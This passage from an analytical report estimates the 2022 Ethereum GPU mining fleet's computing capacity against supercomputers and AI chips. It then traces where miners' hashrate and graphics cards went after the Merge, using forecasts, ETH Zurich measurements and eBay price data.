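| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^20 | 5.2 × 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 2.9–4.0 × 10^20 |
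| 8-bit | 1.7 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.8–1.5 × 10^21 |

The all-new fleet has about one and a half times the capacity of the all-old one at 32 bits, three times at 16 bits, and more than twelve times at 8 bits. Nearly all of the fleet's low-precision capacity was therefore in its newer Nvidia cards, regardless of how many older cards were also mining.

Using the RX 580 to represent the older cards somewhat underestimates what they could do. AMD's later gaming cards, such as the RX 5700 XT and RX 6800, run 16-bit arithmetic at twice their 32-bit speed even without matrix units. Nvidia's GTX 10 series is worse than the RX 580 in this respect. A GTX 1080 Ti does 16-bit arithmetic at a sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed, so its owner would store numbers in 16 bits and calculate in 32.

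### Supercomputers, volunteers and all the world's GPUs

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Its throughput peaked in 2020 at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. Folding@home's programs for graphics cards work mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, and at that precision the mining fleet's nominal capacity was more than 80 times as large. Part of the gap arises because the mining figure is a hardware rating and the Folding@home figure is actual throughput, but even at a third of its rating, the fleet's throughput would have been nearly 30 times Folding@home's. Payment probably explains much of the rest, since miners earned money and Folding@home's volunteers did not.

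Epoch AI notes that Folding@home had more computing power at its peak than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* puts the combined speed of the top 500 at 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in June 2023, nine months after the Merge, and the total for 2022 was a little lower. At 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the mining fleet appears to have had about 40 times the capacity of those supercomputers.

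That ratio compares the fleet's 32-bit speed with the supercomputers' 64-bit speed. The RTX 3070 and 3080 run 64-bit arithmetic at a sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed, and the RX 580 at a sixteenth. At 64 bits, a fleet of RTX 3070s would have had 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and a fleet of RX 580s 10 × 10^18. The supercomputer total is also measured on a standard benchmark, while the fleet figures are peak ratings. Frontier, the fastest machine on the list, reached 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the benchmark, against a peak of 1.7 × 10^18. For the kind of work supercomputers are built to do, the fleet was therefore roughly level with the top 500 on paper, and the older AMD cards were the more useful ones.

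The broadest total comes from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, multiplied each year's worldwide spending on graphics processors by the FLOP/s a dollar typically bought, then removed processors likely to have failed, assuming an average life of six years. Its best guess was 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits, with a range of 1.40 to 7.71 × 10^21, and it later added that these were probably peak figures. The mining fleet would have been about 5% of the best guess, and 3 to 14% across the range.

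The true share may be above 5%. AI Impacts relied on market reports that seem to include graphics built into other chips, such as Apple's, and assumed that this spending bought as many FLOP/s per dollar as spending on separate graphics processors. As a rough check, the 73.55 million desktop cards that manufacturers shipped from October 2020 to March 2022 would total 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s if they averaged 10 TFLOP/s each. Older cards, laptops and data centres would have to supply more than four times that amount to reach the best guess.

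### The AI chips of 2022

The closest comparison in kind is with the chips AI companies were using at the time. Epoch AI's series for Nvidia's AI chips totals 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in the third quarter of 2022. The Ampere generation, whose main AI chip was the A100, accounts for 5.9 × 10^20 of that.

These are almost certainly 16-bit figures. The Ampere total corresponds to 1.9 million chips at the A100's 16-bit rating, but would take 30 million at its 32-bit rating, far more than Nvidia could have sold. The right figure for the mining fleet is therefore 3.4 × 10^20, about half the capacity of all Nvidia's AI chips.

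The fraction could be higher, because Epoch AI's estimates disagree. In the older series, the Ampere total rises by the equivalent of 1.2 million A100s between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2022. Epoch AI's later database of chip sales lists about 589,000 A100s for January to September 2022, although it omits most of January. If the older series overstates Ampere twofold throughout, Nvidia's total falls to about 4 × 10^20 and the miners had more than four-fifths as much.

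| Total | Date | Precision and basis | FLOP/s | Mining fleet at the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | 2020 peak | Mostly 32-bit, throughput | 2.43 × 10^18 | More than 80 times as much |
| 500 fastest supercomputers | June 2023 | 64-bit, measured | 5.2 × 10^18 | About the same |
| All GPUs | Early 2023 | 32-bit, probably peak | 3.95 × 10^21 | About 5% |
| Nvidia's AI chips | Third quarter of 2022 | 16-bit, peak | 4–7 × 10^20 | About 50–85% |

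Those 589,000 A100s would have cost about $7.1 billion at the $12,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, nearly the same as Luxor's $7.19 billion valuation of the fleet's graphics cards. Their theoretical peak was 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, about half that of the mining cards. The comparison favours the mining cards because it uses the price of new A100s but the resale value of used graphics cards. Gaming cards were still a cheap way to buy peak FLOP/s, even at the precision where data-centre chips have the advantage.

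### The fleet in H100-equivalents

Estimates of today's AI capacity are usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. It counts only dedicated AI chips, so its totals exclude the miners' gaming cards.

Epoch AI explains that the choice of 8 bits usually makes little difference, because most AI chips double their speed whenever the numbers become half as long. That holds for the H100 but not for the mining fleet:

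| Precision | Mining fleet (operations/s) | One H100 (operations/s) | Fleet in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.1 × 10^20 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 3.2 million |
| 16-bit | 3.4 × 10^20 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 350,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.979 × 10^15 | 570,000 |

The 32-bit row is of little use for AI, because buyers don't choose the H100 for its ordinary arithmetic units. Dividing the fleet's 32-bit capacity by the H100's 16-bit rating gives about 210,000 H100s, which is too low because it ignores the RTX cards' matrix units.

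The 8-bit row follows Epoch's definition most closely. At 8 bits, however, the RTX 30 series handles only whole numbers, while the H100 also handles floating-point numbers. Whole numbers work for running many finished models but are much less suitable for training, so the 16-bit figure of 350,000 is better for training and the 8-bit figure of 570,000 is better for running models. Varying the newer cards' share from a third to two-thirds gives 290,000 to 410,000 at 16 bits and 410,000 to 730,000 at 8 bits.

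### How small the fleet looks now

In December 2025, Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents among Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's AI chips. It counted about 300,000 at one of the largest sites, the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. The whole mining fleet's nominal 16-bit capacity was therefore slightly greater than that site's and equal to about 2% of the total for those companies' chips.

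Both yardsticks have grown since. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming chips take three months to go into service. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If cumulative sales kept growing at that rate after 2025, they reached about 48 million by the end of November 2026, though this extrapolation is not Epoch's.

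The largest site has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's data on individual data centres, New Carlisle set a record of 470,000 H100-equivalents when it expanded in late December 2025, and Meta's Prometheus raised it to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million from July 2026.

| Yardstick | H100-equivalents | Fleet as a share, 16-bit | Fleet as a share, 8-bit |
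|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip stock, December 2025 | 15.7 million | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| AI chips sold by the end of November 2026 (extrapolated) | 48 million | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| New Carlisle, as counted in the December 2025 article | 300,000 | 117% | 190% |
| Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 46% | 75% |
| Colossus 2, projected for July 2026 | 1.1 million | 32% | 52% |

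The mining fleet's computing capacity had rivalled that of Nvidia's AI chips on paper, but four years later it equalled only about 1% of the AI chip stock, and a single data centre could match it. This comparison holds the fleet's capacity at its September 2022 level, so the whole change comes from the growth of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom ships the equivalent of the mining fleet's 8-bit capacity every four weeks.

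The newer hardware also needs far less electricity for the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives New Carlisle about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment in November 2026, and Epoch's site data projected 820,000 H100-equivalents there from June. McDonald's estimate for the mining fleet, without cooling and transmission losses, is 2.09 GW. New Carlisle has roughly three to five times the fleet's nominal capacity per watt, depending on the precision. The real gap is wider, because the 2.09 GW estimate is for cards mining with slowed processors, and they would have drawn more with their arithmetic units running at full speed.

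## Where the hashrate went after the Merge

The Merge ended payments for mining Ethereum, but the same cards could still mine other coins. Those coins also have public ledgers, so researchers could track the hashrate that moved to them much as they had measured Ethereum's.

### The forecast and its arithmetic

A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera calculated how much of Ethereum's 874 TH/s other coins could support. They concentrated on Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016 and uses a slightly modified Ethash, and on Ravencoin and Ergo, which have their own algorithms. Together these three could support 139 TH/s, or 15.88% of the total, before a miner with average hardware and electricity at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour stopped making a profit. All the other coins they looked at could support less than 1 TH/s.

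The limit exists because a coin pays out roughly the same amount each day however many people mine it. When more miners arrive, the difficulty rises and each guess earns less. Mining stops paying for the average machine when the whole network's electricity bill equals the coin's whole payout:

break-even hashrate = daily payout ÷ daily electricity cost of 1 MH/s

For Ethereum Classic the numbers work out as follows:

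1. Luxor's average machine used 2.55 joules per million guesses, so 1 MH/s drew 2.55 W, or 0.0612 kWh a day. At $0.03 per kilowatt-hour, that cost 0.18 cents.
2. Harper and Vera put the break-even hashrate at that price at 282 TH/s. The coin must therefore have been paying its miners about $518,000 a day.
3. At $0.06, each MH/s cost twice as much to run, so the same payout could support only 141 TH/s.
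4. Ethereum Classic already had about 50 TH/s, which left room for roughly 91 more. Ravencoin and Ergo account for the other 48 TH/s in the forecast.

Ethereum itself was paying about $22 million a day. According to The Block, the leading alternatives paid just over $1 million between them.

The 139 TH/s forecast depends on coin prices, electricity prices and hardware. For example, an ASIC that used 1.57 joules per million guesses could have kept mining Ethereum Classic with electricity at $0.03 per kilowatt-hour until the network reached 460 TH/s. Ethan Vera, then Luxor's chief operating officer (not Erick Vera, who co-wrote the forecast), gave The Block a rougher estimate of 100 TH/s. He expected only miners with new cards and electricity below $0.03 to survive. Both estimates implied that home miners, who pay household electricity rates, would leave first.

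### Counting the arrivals

Kiffer and colleagues at ETH Zurich made the most careful measurement of where the hashrate went. From the 100 largest proof-of-work coins, they picked those whose hashrate visibly jumped around the Merge, then added two coins that split off from Ethereum at the switch. They could not simply add up the hashrates, because a guess takes a different amount of work in each algorithm. An RTX 3060 Ti makes 2.45 times as many guesses per second on Ergo as on Ethereum, but only half as many on Ravencoin.

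To express all hashrates in Ethash terms, the researchers took 12 cards that buying guides had recommended for Ethereum and collected each card's speed on each algorithm from several mining sites. They then divided each speed by the card's Ethash speed to get a conversion factor. The factors ranged from 1.72 to 2.45 for Ergo, with a median of 1.94, and from 0.37 to 0.69 for Ravencoin, with a median of 0.48.

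Nobody knows which cards moved to which coin, so the researchers calculated a minimum for the Ethereum hashrate that moved. They divided each coin's increase in hashrate by the highest factor, meaning the highest ratio of a card's hashrate on that coin to its hashrate on Ethereum. Ergo's hashrate rose by 123.3 TH/s between 7 and 15 September. If the whole increase came from the cards best suited to Ergo, those cards had supplied 123.3 ÷ 2.45 = 50.3 TH/s of Ethereum's hashrate. Using the median factor gives 63.5 TH/s.

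| Coin | Minimum increase (Ethash TH/s) | Median increase (Ethash TH/s) | Minimum as a share of Ethereum's hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 226.6 | 258.3 | 25.9% |
| Ergo | 50.3 | 63.5 | 5.8% |
| EthereumPoW | 46.2 | 46.2 | 5.3% |
| Ravencoin | 21.7 | 31.2 | 2.5% |
| Ethereum Fair | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.7% |
| All others in the study | 7.4 | 13.0 | 0.8% |
| Total | 358.1 | 418.1 | 41.0% |

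At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's hashrate had moved to other coins. Using the median factors gives 48%, which is probably closer to the truth. More than half of the gap between the two figures comes from Ethereum Classic. Eleven of the 12 cards mined it at almost the same speed as Ethereum, while the GTX 1080 Ti was 14% faster. The 41% minimum assumes that all the hashrate that moved to Ethereum Classic came from that one model.

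Press reports at the time gave much larger figures for Ergo's hashrate. Haig, in *More Than 80% of Ethereum Miners Pull the Plug After Merge*, reported that it reached 234 TH/s on the day of the Merge, compared with 149 TH/s in the ETH Zurich data. Both figures come from the statistics site 2Miners, and neither is converted to an Ethash equivalent. The reason for the gap is unclear.

### The two new forks

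EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair were attempts to carry on mining Ethereum itself. Anyone can fork a public blockchain, which means copying it, balances included, and continuing it under different rules. Harper's *What Will Ethereum Miners Do After the Merge to Ethereum 2.0?* traces EthereumPoW to a mostly Chinese group of miners. Its public face, Chandler Guo, had also helped create Ethereum Classic. The group removed the difficulty bomb and gave the chain its own identity number so that nobody could replay a payment from one chain on the other. It also decided to send the fees that Ethereum destroyed to a shared wallet managed by "miners and the community". Harper called the wallet a brazen choice and expected it to drive many miners away.

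Much of Ethereum's activity, and therefore much of its miners' fee income, depended on stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars. The fork duplicated every one of these tokens, but the companies would honour only one set. The two largest issuers chose the proof-of-stake chain, so their tokens on the proof-of-work chain could not be redeemed.

EthereumPoW began with 2,048 empty blocks, as its organizers had announced before the Merge (Locke, 2022). By 16 September it had 80 to 90 TH/s, which f2pool (2022) thought could come from a mix of ASICs and graphics cards. According to Kiffer and colleagues, a very small number of miners did nearly all the mining in the first 25 hours, at an extremely low difficulty, and earned unusually large rewards. A week later the hashrate had fallen below 28 TH/s, though it then recovered to 45 TH/s. The price of the coin fell from $51.50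 on the day of the Merge to a low of $5.31, according to CryptoSlate's *Miners flee PoW tokens as token prices tank, GPU value flounders*.

Luxor's forecast left out EthereumPoW, but its break-even formula works well on that coin. By Haig's figures, EthereumPoW was paying miners $144,500 a day in late September. With electricity at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour and average efficiency, that supports 39 TH/s, close to the coin's hashrate of 45 TH/s at the time.

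Ethereum Fair remained a minor coin, and a single large miner controlled it from the start. The arrival of Ethereum's miners hardly changed how concentrated mining was on the older coins.

### From the peak to the following March

The spike lasted a few days, and the hashrate then declined slowly through the winter. By 1 March 2023 the five main coins had kept 30% of the inflow, which is at least 12% of Ethereum's former hashrate, or 14% with the median factors. The abstract of the version that Kiffer and colleagues published in 2025 gives only the 30% figure, which could be mistaken for a share of Ethereum's hashrate.

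Reddit user RxBrad kept a weekly tally of the mining that continued after the Merge, which DSHR's Blog quotes. According to the tally, 23.29% of Ethereum's former mining was still running a month after the Merge, with 15.68% on Ethash-family coins and 7.61% on others. Ethereum's former total was equivalent to about 14.6 million RTX 3070s, the tally's unit, so the equivalent of about 3.4 million were still mining.

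CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022) gives Ethan Vera's estimate for autumn 2022 as 200 TH/s, which is almost exactly what RxBrad's percentage comes to.

| Date | Source | Former Ethereum hashrate on other coins (TH/s) | Share of 874 TH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of early September 2022 | Harper and Vera | 139 | 16% |
| 15 September 2022 | Kiffer and colleagues | 358–418 | 41–48% |
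| Mid-October 2022 | RxBrad | 204 | 23% |
| November 2022 | Ethan Vera | 200 | 23% |
| 1 March 2023 | Kiffer and colleagues | 105–122 | 12–14% |

Mining income fell much further than the number of miners alone would suggest, because the remaining coins were worth so little. Kiffer and colleagues added up each coin's block rewards and fees, converted them to dollars at the hourly price, and divided by the coin's hashrate in Ethash terms. Five months after the Merge, all the coins paid about the same per unit of work, 87.7% less than Ethereum had paid.

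Before the Merge, Ethereum miners earned $22.1 million a day, or about 2.5 cents a day per MH/s. The fall in income after the Merge would have cut that rate to 0.31 cents, reducing an RTX 3070's daily income from about $1.55 to 19 cents. A machine of average efficiency could have broken even with electricity at 41 cents per kilowatt-hour before the Merge, but only at about 5 cents afterwards.

### Why the forecast was wrong in September and nearly right by March

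A break-even calculation gives the hashrate at which mining settles, but not how long miners will take to get there. A quarter of Ethereum's hashrate had just moved to Ethereum Classic when the network reached 308 TH/s on 15 September. At that hashrate, a payout of $518,000 a day covers an average machine's electricity only if power costs less than about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) reports that Ethan Vera wrote the same day that even new hardware on power below 3 cents was losing money there.

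Trying another coin cost miners very little because they already owned their cards, and a day's electricity for a typical card cost about 26 cents at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Most had mined Ethereum right up to the Merge, so they all started looking for a replacement at the same time. Hiveon, the maker of HiveOS, told CoinDesk this created a "vicious cycle" in which miners flooded a coin until it no longer paid, then moved together to the next one. Some automated the switching. Hive, the listed company, had a program that switched its cards to whichever coin paid best and then exchanged the proceeds for bitcoin. NiceHash, a marketplace for hashrate that offers similar software, attracted many miners in the first 24 hours, but its customers then fell from about 1 million to 600,000.

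The effect of these swings on a coin depended on how it adjusted its mining difficulty. Ravencoin adjusts every minute, and in late September it still had about three-quarters of its peak hashrate. Ergo adjusted slowly, so its difficulty, which had climbed as large miners joined, stayed high after they left. The remaining miners had to spend far more to find a block than it was worth. By late September Ergo's hashrate was back to 25.9 TH/s, slightly less than before the Merge, and its developers eventually changed the rules to fix the problem.

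Over the following months, losses drove miners out until the average machine broke even at an electricity price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Harper and Vera had assumed 6 cents, which is the main reason their forecast of 16% came close to the measured 12 to 14%. There was also some luck, because errors in the forecast partly offset each other. Within weeks of the Merge, Ethereum Classic had lost 26% of its value and Ravencoin 46%, which proportionally reduced the hashrate each could support. The forecast also left out EthereumPoW and miners who kept running at a loss, both of which raised the measured share.

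### Mining at a loss

Tom's Hardware's *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge* (2022) listed 21 current cards just after the Merge, assuming electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Five made a profit, and the best, the Radeon RX 6800 XT, made 6 cents a day. By 18 September almost none were profitable, and most were losing at least 10 cents a day. A month after the Merge, according to RxBrad, no coin was profitable at that electricity price. Even at $0.05, only 13.82% of the remaining mining was on coins that covered the cards' own electricity.

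The most common explanation for mining at a loss is speculation. A miner who expects a coin to rise tenfold may not mind paying slightly more than today's price for it. One hobbyist who spoke to The Block before the Merge had kept 99% of the ether he mined. Tom's Hardware objected that anyone so confident should simply buy the coin. Someone who spends 30 cents on electricity to mine 20 cents' worth of coins could have bought 30 cents' worth instead.

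That objection doesn't apply to people who wanted the heat. Nearly all the electricity a card draws ends up warming the room, so for anyone who would otherwise run an electric heater, the coins offset part of the heating bill. Kiffer and colleagues quote a miner who heated a workshop with mining rigs and found it cheaper than propane even when the mining lost money. Such people would switch off their rigs in spring. The study's last measurement was on 1 March, at the end of the northern winter, so it may overstate how much of the mining was permanent.

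Others kept mining because they believed in it or enjoyed it. The losses were small for anyone with a few cards. At 10 cents a day per card, a six-card rig lost about $18 a month. A farm with 10,000 cards would have lost $1,000 a day, and it could use its space and power for Bitcoin machines instead.

### How much of it was graphics cards

All these percentages include some hashrate from ASICs. Kiffer and colleagues don't separate it out, on the grounds that few people used ASICs for Ethash. Including ASICs makes little difference at the peak but could make a large one by March, because their owners had good reason to keep mining. With revenue of 0.31 cents a day per MH/s, an Innosilicon A11 Pro broke even at an electricity price of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a Jasminer X4 at about 27 cents. As early as November 2022, NiceHash's marketing chief told CoinDesk that ASICs increasingly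 dominated Ethereum Classic and that people with graphics cards mostly chose Ravencoin.

If ASICs had supplied a tenth of Ethereum's hashrate, or 87 TH/s, and all of them were still running on 1 March, graphics cards would have supplied only 18 to 35 of the 105 to 122 TH/s that remained. That is 2 to 4% of what the cards had produced on Ethereum. If ASICs had supplied a twentieth, that figure would be 7 to 9%. In a fleet of about 17 million cards, 0.4 to 1.6 million would then still have been mining five and a half months after the Merge. The number would be lower if the cards still mining were mostly the faster models, and higher if many ASICs had shut down.

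In mid-October the cards' share was certainly larger. An Ethash ASIC cannot mine coins outside the Ethash family, so the 7.61% that RxBrad found on those coins came from graphics cards. That is about 8% of the cards' former hashrate, not counting any cards that were mining Ethereum Classic.

The count could also be too low because it leaves out some coins. The ETH Zurich team picked coins whose hashrate visibly jumped in September, and its March figure covers only the five largest. A coin that gained miners gradually over the winter would not appear in that figure. CoinDesk reported an inflow to Beam, and the hobbyist who talked to The Block was considering Flux, but neither coin is in the study. Monero is better known but matters less, because its hashrate rose by less than a fifth at the Merge and soon fell below its earlier level.

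The result also depends on the starting date. Ethereum Classic's hashrate was about 30 TH/s when Harper wrote in August and 50 TH/s on 7 September. K33's *Ethereum miners are migrating to Ethereum Classic* (2022) reported before the Merge that this hashrate had more than doubled since July. If the 20 TH/s added between August and 7 September came from miners leaving Ethereum early, the share remaining in March rises by about two percentage points. But Ethereum Classic's price had also risen by as much as 140% since mid-July, which would have attracted miners in any case.

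Other published percentages differ for similar reasons. Ethan Vera described his figure of 200 TH/s as fewer than 20% of Ethereum's miners, which is true only if the network's total exceeded 1,000 TH/s, as it did in the spring of 2022. Measured against the 874 TH/s of early September, the share is 23%. Forkast's *ETC mining hashrate reaches ATH after 'Merge'; two proof-of-work chains are rising* put Ethereum Classic and the two forks at about 30% of Ethereum's peak hashrate, but that figure includes miners who were already mining Ethereum Classic before the Merge.

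### The same coins in 2026

Ethereum Classic is the only one of these coins that still has a large hashrate. The table gives each network's hashrate without converting it to Ethash terms.

| Coin | 7 September 2022 (TH/s) | 15 September 2022 (TH/s) | February 2026 (TH/s) | Later in 2026 (TH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 49.7 | 308 | 215 | 183 |
| Ergo | 26.1 | 149 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
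| Ravencoin | 3.8 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 0.46 |
| EthereumPoW | – | 46.2 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

The February figures come from WhatToMine. The later ones come from MiningBoard's *Best Ethereum Classic Miners in 2026* (2026) and *Ergo Hashrate*, and from WhatToMine's *Ravencoin (RVN) Estimated Mining Rewards* and *EthereumPoW (ETHW) Estimated Mining Rewards*. Judging by their block numbers, the Ergo figure dates from about October and the EthereumPoW figure from about November.

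Ethereum Classic's hashrate can hardly be coming from graphics cards. The coin cost $7.13 in November 2026, about a quarter of its price in the weeks after the Merge, so the network paid roughly 0.04 cents a day per MH/s. An average mining card of 2022 would need electricity at 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour to break even. The Jasminer X44-P, an ASIC that MiningBoard listed in October, uses 0.08 joules per million guesses, about a thirtieth as much as the average machine of 2022. It should still make a profit of around $5 a day with electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. MiningBoard shows it losing $4.56 a day, but that is exactly the cost of its electricity, so the site seems to have left out the income.

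Ergo, Ravencoin and EthereumPoW, where cards face less competition from ASICs, now have a combined hashrate of about 3 TH/s in Ethash terms (converted with the median factors), or 0.4% of Ethereum's hashrate before the Merge. A few smaller coins have gained hashrate. Zano, for example, rose from 0.1 TH/s on the day of the Merge to 1.1 TH/s in February 2026. WhatToMine's list that month showed no profit on any coin for a miner with three RTX 3070s. Grin, the best earner, brought in 62 cents a day for $1.30 of electricity, and Ethereum Classic brought in 10 cents. The same three cards had made about $4.60 a day on Ethereum. In the spring, only a new coin called Pearl was profitable, and its income per card had halved by the end of May, according to NewMaxx (2026), in *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*.

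## What happened to the cards that stopped mining

About 17 million graphics cards were mining Ethereum just before the Merge. By March 2023, perhaps 0.4 to 1.6 million of them were mining other coins, and more than 15 million had stopped. No complete record shows where the stopped cards went, so the evidence comes from auction records, company reports and a few anecdotes.

### Used-card prices through 2022

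Most of the fall in card prices came before the Merge. Harper's figures show a drop of about 60% for the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 in the year to August 2022, and come from Tom's Hardware's monthly eBay averages. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) lists the average RTX 3080 at $1,637 in the first half of October 2021, $665 in August 2022 and $562 in October 2022, the first full month without Ethereum mining. Nine-tenths of that year's decline had happened by August.

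| Average eBay price (2022) | May | June | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $641 | $518 | $463 | $409 | $376 | $390 |
| RTX 3080 | $899 | $728 | $665 | $585 | $562 | $594 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,438 | $1,098 | $957 | $834 | $812 | $871 |
| Radeon RX 5700 XT | $449 | $314 | $276 | $206 | $177 | $167 |

Miners had started selling their cards months before the Merge. Tom's Hardware reported in June that more mining firms were shutting down and selling their stock as ether fell to its lowest price since January 2021. In China, miners auctioned cards in livestreams. *Merchants Are Selling Mining GPUs in Chinese Livestream Auctions* (Li, 2022) describes a "nearly new" RTX 3060 Ti that sold for 2,699 yuan (about $402), when a new one cost 3,500 to 4,000 yuan. The eBay average that month was $461. PC Gamer's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions*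 reports RTX 3080s from 3,500 yuan (roughly $520) on the second-hand site Xianyu. The site had also filled with mining cards a year earlier, after China banned mining, according to The Block's *Chinese crypto miners are dumping GPUs on secondhand trading site* (2021).

The fall in hashrate is consistent with these reports. The central estimates put the fleet at 21 million cards at the May peak and 17 million in early September, which implies that about 4 million cards had stopped mining before the Merge.

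Many people expected a much bigger sell-off to follow. *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, in Tom's Hardware, said it was hard to imagine that a good part of the 20 million mining cards would not be sold within a month or two. Harper forecast that prices would fall by another 15% by the end of the year in the best case, 25% in the middle case and 50% in the worst. The three RTX cards in the table lost 15 to 19% from August to October, then recovered slightly to 9 to 16% below August in November, which was close to Harper's best case or a little better.

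### Can prices show how many cards miners sold?

In June 2022, average card prices fell by 17 to 20%, and the number of cards sold on eBay fell by 4%. Extra supply alone would have lowered prices but raised sales, so the fall in both points to weaker demand. Miners had been among the keenest buyers. In November, prices of most RTX 30-series cards rose and so did sales, which points to stronger demand around Black Friday.

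Nvidia also announced its next generation of cards in the week after the Merge. Tom's Hardware noticed that much of September's drop came shortly after that announcement, which would have lowered the price of older cards even without the Merge.

Comparing models removes some of these influences. Cards with 4 GB of memory could not mine Ethereum in 2022, so their prices give an idea of what the market did without miners. From August to November:

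- five models with 4 GB lost between 7 and 22%;
- the RTX 3080 and 3090, both excellent mining cards, lost 11 and 9%;
- the GTX 1660 Super, a common mining card, lost 26%;
- the Radeon RX 5600 XT, 5700 and 5700 XT lost between 32 and 41%.

The Radeon RX 5500 XT is the clearest case because AMD sold it with either 4 or 8 GB. The 4 GB version lost 7% and the 8 GB version 23%, though fewer than 100 of either sold on eBay in any of these months. The end of mining evidently hurt the older AMD cards. Its effect on the fastest Nvidia cards is hard to see, either because buyers had expected the Merge or because gamers wanted those cards anyway. These figures can't be used to count the cards.

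Sales volumes are more direct evidence. The table totals sales of all the older models that Tom's Hardware tracked in each period, excluding the newly launched RTX 40 series and Intel's cards.

| Period (2022) | Cards sold on eBay | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| June | 12,313 | 410 |
| 1–14 September | 5,279 | 377 |
| 15–30 September | 10,044 | 628 |
| October | 18,488 | 596 |
| November | 19,178 | 639 |

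Daily card sales rose by two-thirds right after the Merge and stayed at that level. By the end of November, people had sold about 19,000 more cards than they would have at the early-September pace. That is about one extra sale for every 700 of the roughly 13 million cards that had stopped mining by mid-October.

The estimate of 19,000 former mining cards sold on eBay could be too low. Miners were already selling in early September, so the baseline includes some of their cards, and the list omits the RX 580, the GTX 10 series and other old models that made up a large part of the fleet. The estimate could also be too high, because some of the extra sellers were surely gamers making room for a new RTX 4090, and Tom's Hardware cautions that not every recorded eBay sale goes through. Even if the true number were ten times higher, eBay would account for only a tiny share of the former mining cards.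 Either most cards were sold elsewhere, for example in China or in bulk deals between dealers, or their owners did not sell them that autumn.

Miners had a strong reason to sell. An RTX 3070 sold for $376 in October. The following March, the same card earned about 19 cents a day from mining, and at that rate it would have taken more than five years to make $376, even with free electricity.

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware, but the survey can't be used to count the cards that stopped mining. It reports each model's share of the computers surveyed, not a number of cards. An RTX 3070 from a mining farm also looks the same in the survey as one bought new, and a model's share can change because different people answered.

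### Kept, stored or broken

Some cards could stay in the computers where they had mined. About 700,000 cards, and possibly as many as 2 million, had each been the only one mining in its computer, according to the estimate from Nanopool's workers. Most owners of these cards probably just stopped the mining program and kept playing games.

Other miners held on in the hope that cryptocurrencies would recover, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptominers Repurpose GPU Farms Amid AI Hardware Shortage*, from May 2023. The most concrete evidence of storage comes from KrisFix, a German repair shop that received dozens of dead Radeon RX 6800 and 6900 cards, some with cracked chips. Notebookcheck reported that most of the customers had no original invoice and had bought their cards online from third parties at about the same time. TechRadar's *Finger of blame for cracked AMD GPUs points at crypto-miners*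 says the shop concluded that a mining farm had probably kept the cards somewhere humid and sold them in late November or early December 2022. If that is right, one farm waited more than two months after the Merge to sell. But the shop inferred this from broken cards, and nobody identified the farm.

Mining did not necessarily ruin a card. The usual weak point was the thermal pads that carry heat away from the memory. Tom's Hardware estimated that an owner could replace them in an hour for $25. One of its writers replaced the pads on a friend's former mining RTX 3080, and the memory temperature fell from over 104°C to between 74 and 80°C in games. The site also relayed a report of a used RTX 3080 with only 8 of its 10 GB of memory still working. No one has published a count of cards that miners threw away.

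### Hive and Hut 8

Mining companies with better cards could also rent them out for AI and other heavy calculations, which the industry calls high-performance computing (HPC). Two listed companies tried this publicly, and their reports can be used to compare what they announced with what they did.

Hive had 38,000 Nvidia cards and had spent $66 million on them in early 2021 alone, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023). The company said in *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture* that it was turning the whole fleet into cloud infrastructure. In May 2023 it aimed to increase its revenue from high-performance computing tenfold, from about $1 million a year to $10 million in 2024. By July its chief executive was talking of $100 million a year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue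 from GPU computing*, which would require about $2,600 a year from each of the 38,000 cards.

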